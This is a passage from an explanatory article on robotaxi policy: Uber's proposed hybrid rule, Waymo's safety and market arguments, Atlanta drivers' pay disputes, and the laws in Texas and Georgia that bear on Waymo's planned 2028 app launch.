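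These are real problems, but most don't require a single app. Someone in San Francisco who needs a human driver can open Uber. Waymo makes the same argument, saying it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities without a hybrid rule, according to HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*. The argument would fail if robotaxis took so much business from human drivers that many quit, leaving too few for the people who need them.

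Lawmakers could also address the problems more directly, without requiring Waymo to sell rides through a competitor. The revised Washington bill would have made operators spread their cars across all eight of the city's wards according to demand. It would also have set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible robotaxis and, for three years, put a quarter of the fee revenue left after running costs into retraining displaced drivers.

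Waymo's main public argument is safety. In New Jersey, it said its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, New Jersey 101.5 reported. If robotaxis are that much safer, a rule that keeps 85% of rides with human drivers will lead to injuries and deaths that robotaxis would have prevented. But this is an argument for having more Waymos on the road, whichever app sends them. It is a reason to oppose a hybrid rule only if the rule leads Waymo to deploy fewer cars, as the New Jersey limit surely would.

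Waymo also says the law shouldn't confine robotaxis to particular kinds of network. This position serves its commercial interest, because an open market lets it keep the fare and the customer.

Uber loses its commission if robotaxi companies sell their own rides. It is now on the same side as unions it once fought. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that the pressure had helped to delay robotaxis but that the union wasn't counting on Uber's support to last. HCAMag reported that robotaxi bills stalled in about half a dozen states in 2026, largely over jobs.

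Congress could take some of these decisions away from the states. In February 2026, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set national safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles. An industry group that represents Waymo supports it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The final wording would determine whether such a law also overrides a quota for human drivers, which regulates a business more than a vehicle.

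### What has happened to drivers' pay

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says drivers have had lower pay, longer waits between rides and fewer fares since Waymos arrived on Uber in June 2025. In late August 2026, Liza Ramsey of the union asked city council members for a fee of 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride to fund training and grants for displaced drivers. The union also wants limits on the number of robotaxis, more published data and a ban on airport pick-ups.

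Ramsey acknowledged that the union has no combined figures. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that members share stories and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group, and that Ramsey said higher petrol, insurance and maintenance costs could also be to blame. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half*, some drivers said their earnings had halved in a year and blamed pay algorithms as well as robotaxis.

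The screenshots are good evidence that some drivers are earning less, but they can't show what a typical driver earns, because people whose pay has fallen are the most likely to post.

Waymo alone is also unlikely to have halved pay across Atlanta, based on a rough estimate. If half of the 400 or so Waymos on Uber are there, they make perhaps 6,000 trips a day, about as many as 400 drivers would. Uber says one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, most of them part-time, which would raise the figure to 800 drivers. Washington has about 35,000 gig workers, including couriers, so Atlanta probably has many thousands of drivers. Those who work mainly in the areas Waymo serves could still have lost a lot of pay.

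Khosrowshahi disputes the union's account. He said on a podcast that Uber's drivers in Austin and Atlanta are "making more money". Uber's policy paper makes a weaker claim, that trips are up and earnings have "stayed consistent" in those two cities and Phoenix, and gives no figures. Uber's claim in February that drivers earned more per hour could be true even if some were getting fewer hours of work.

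In June Khosrowshahi told Fast Company that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Austin and Atlanta, partly to protect the earnings of its existing drivers. This may be the best explanation of how pay could hold up while robotaxis take some trips. The loss then falls on people who would otherwise have started driving for Uber, and they don't appear in any average of drivers' pay.

Uber contrasts these cities with San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it says hourly earnings fell last year as drivers competed with robotaxi-only apps. But the two California cities also had many more Waymos. A robotaxi takes work from drivers whichever app sends it, and a busier robotaxi takes more. Uber's better argument is that a hybrid network needs fewer robotaxis.

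Even then, drivers' pay depends on how Uber assigns trips. Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin suggest in a working paper that a badly managed mix of drivers and robotaxis can lower drivers' income and worsen service, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

Waymo has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. By comparison, the union's fee would raise $1.1 million to $2.2 million a year on 6,000 robotaxi rides a day in Atlanta.

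### The law in Texas and Georgia

Neither Texas nor Georgia has a rule like the one Uber wants in New Jersey. Georgia's Senate Bill 219, a 2017 law, lets a car operate without a human driver if it is registered and insured, can obey traffic law and can stop safely on its own when its system fails. Axios reports that Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles and that some of the Atlanta union's demands would require state action.

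Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which since May 2026 has required companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. A company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The department can restrict or suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

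The Texas permit covers the driving but not the app. Waymo already sells rides through its own app in Dallas, and Tesla does the same in Austin, so Texas allows a robotaxi-only service. Waymo has no such direct precedent in Georgia, but the state's 2017 law doesn't require robotaxis to share an app with human drivers. Under current law, Waymo can launch its own app in both cities in January 2028.

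Lawmakers could still change that. Uber says it will promote the hybrid model in other states as they write their robotaxi laws. Before the launch, Texas's legislature has one regular session, starting in January 2027, while Georgia's meets every year. A more immediate risk in Texas is that the state restricts Waymo's authorisation if its cars keep passing stopped school buses. That restriction would also take the cars off Uber's app.

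Access to Atlanta's airport is a smaller obstacle, which the city can control. Waymos booked through Uber don't serve the airport now, and if officials ban robotaxi pick-ups there, as the union wants, Waymo's app will launch without some of the city's most dependable trips.
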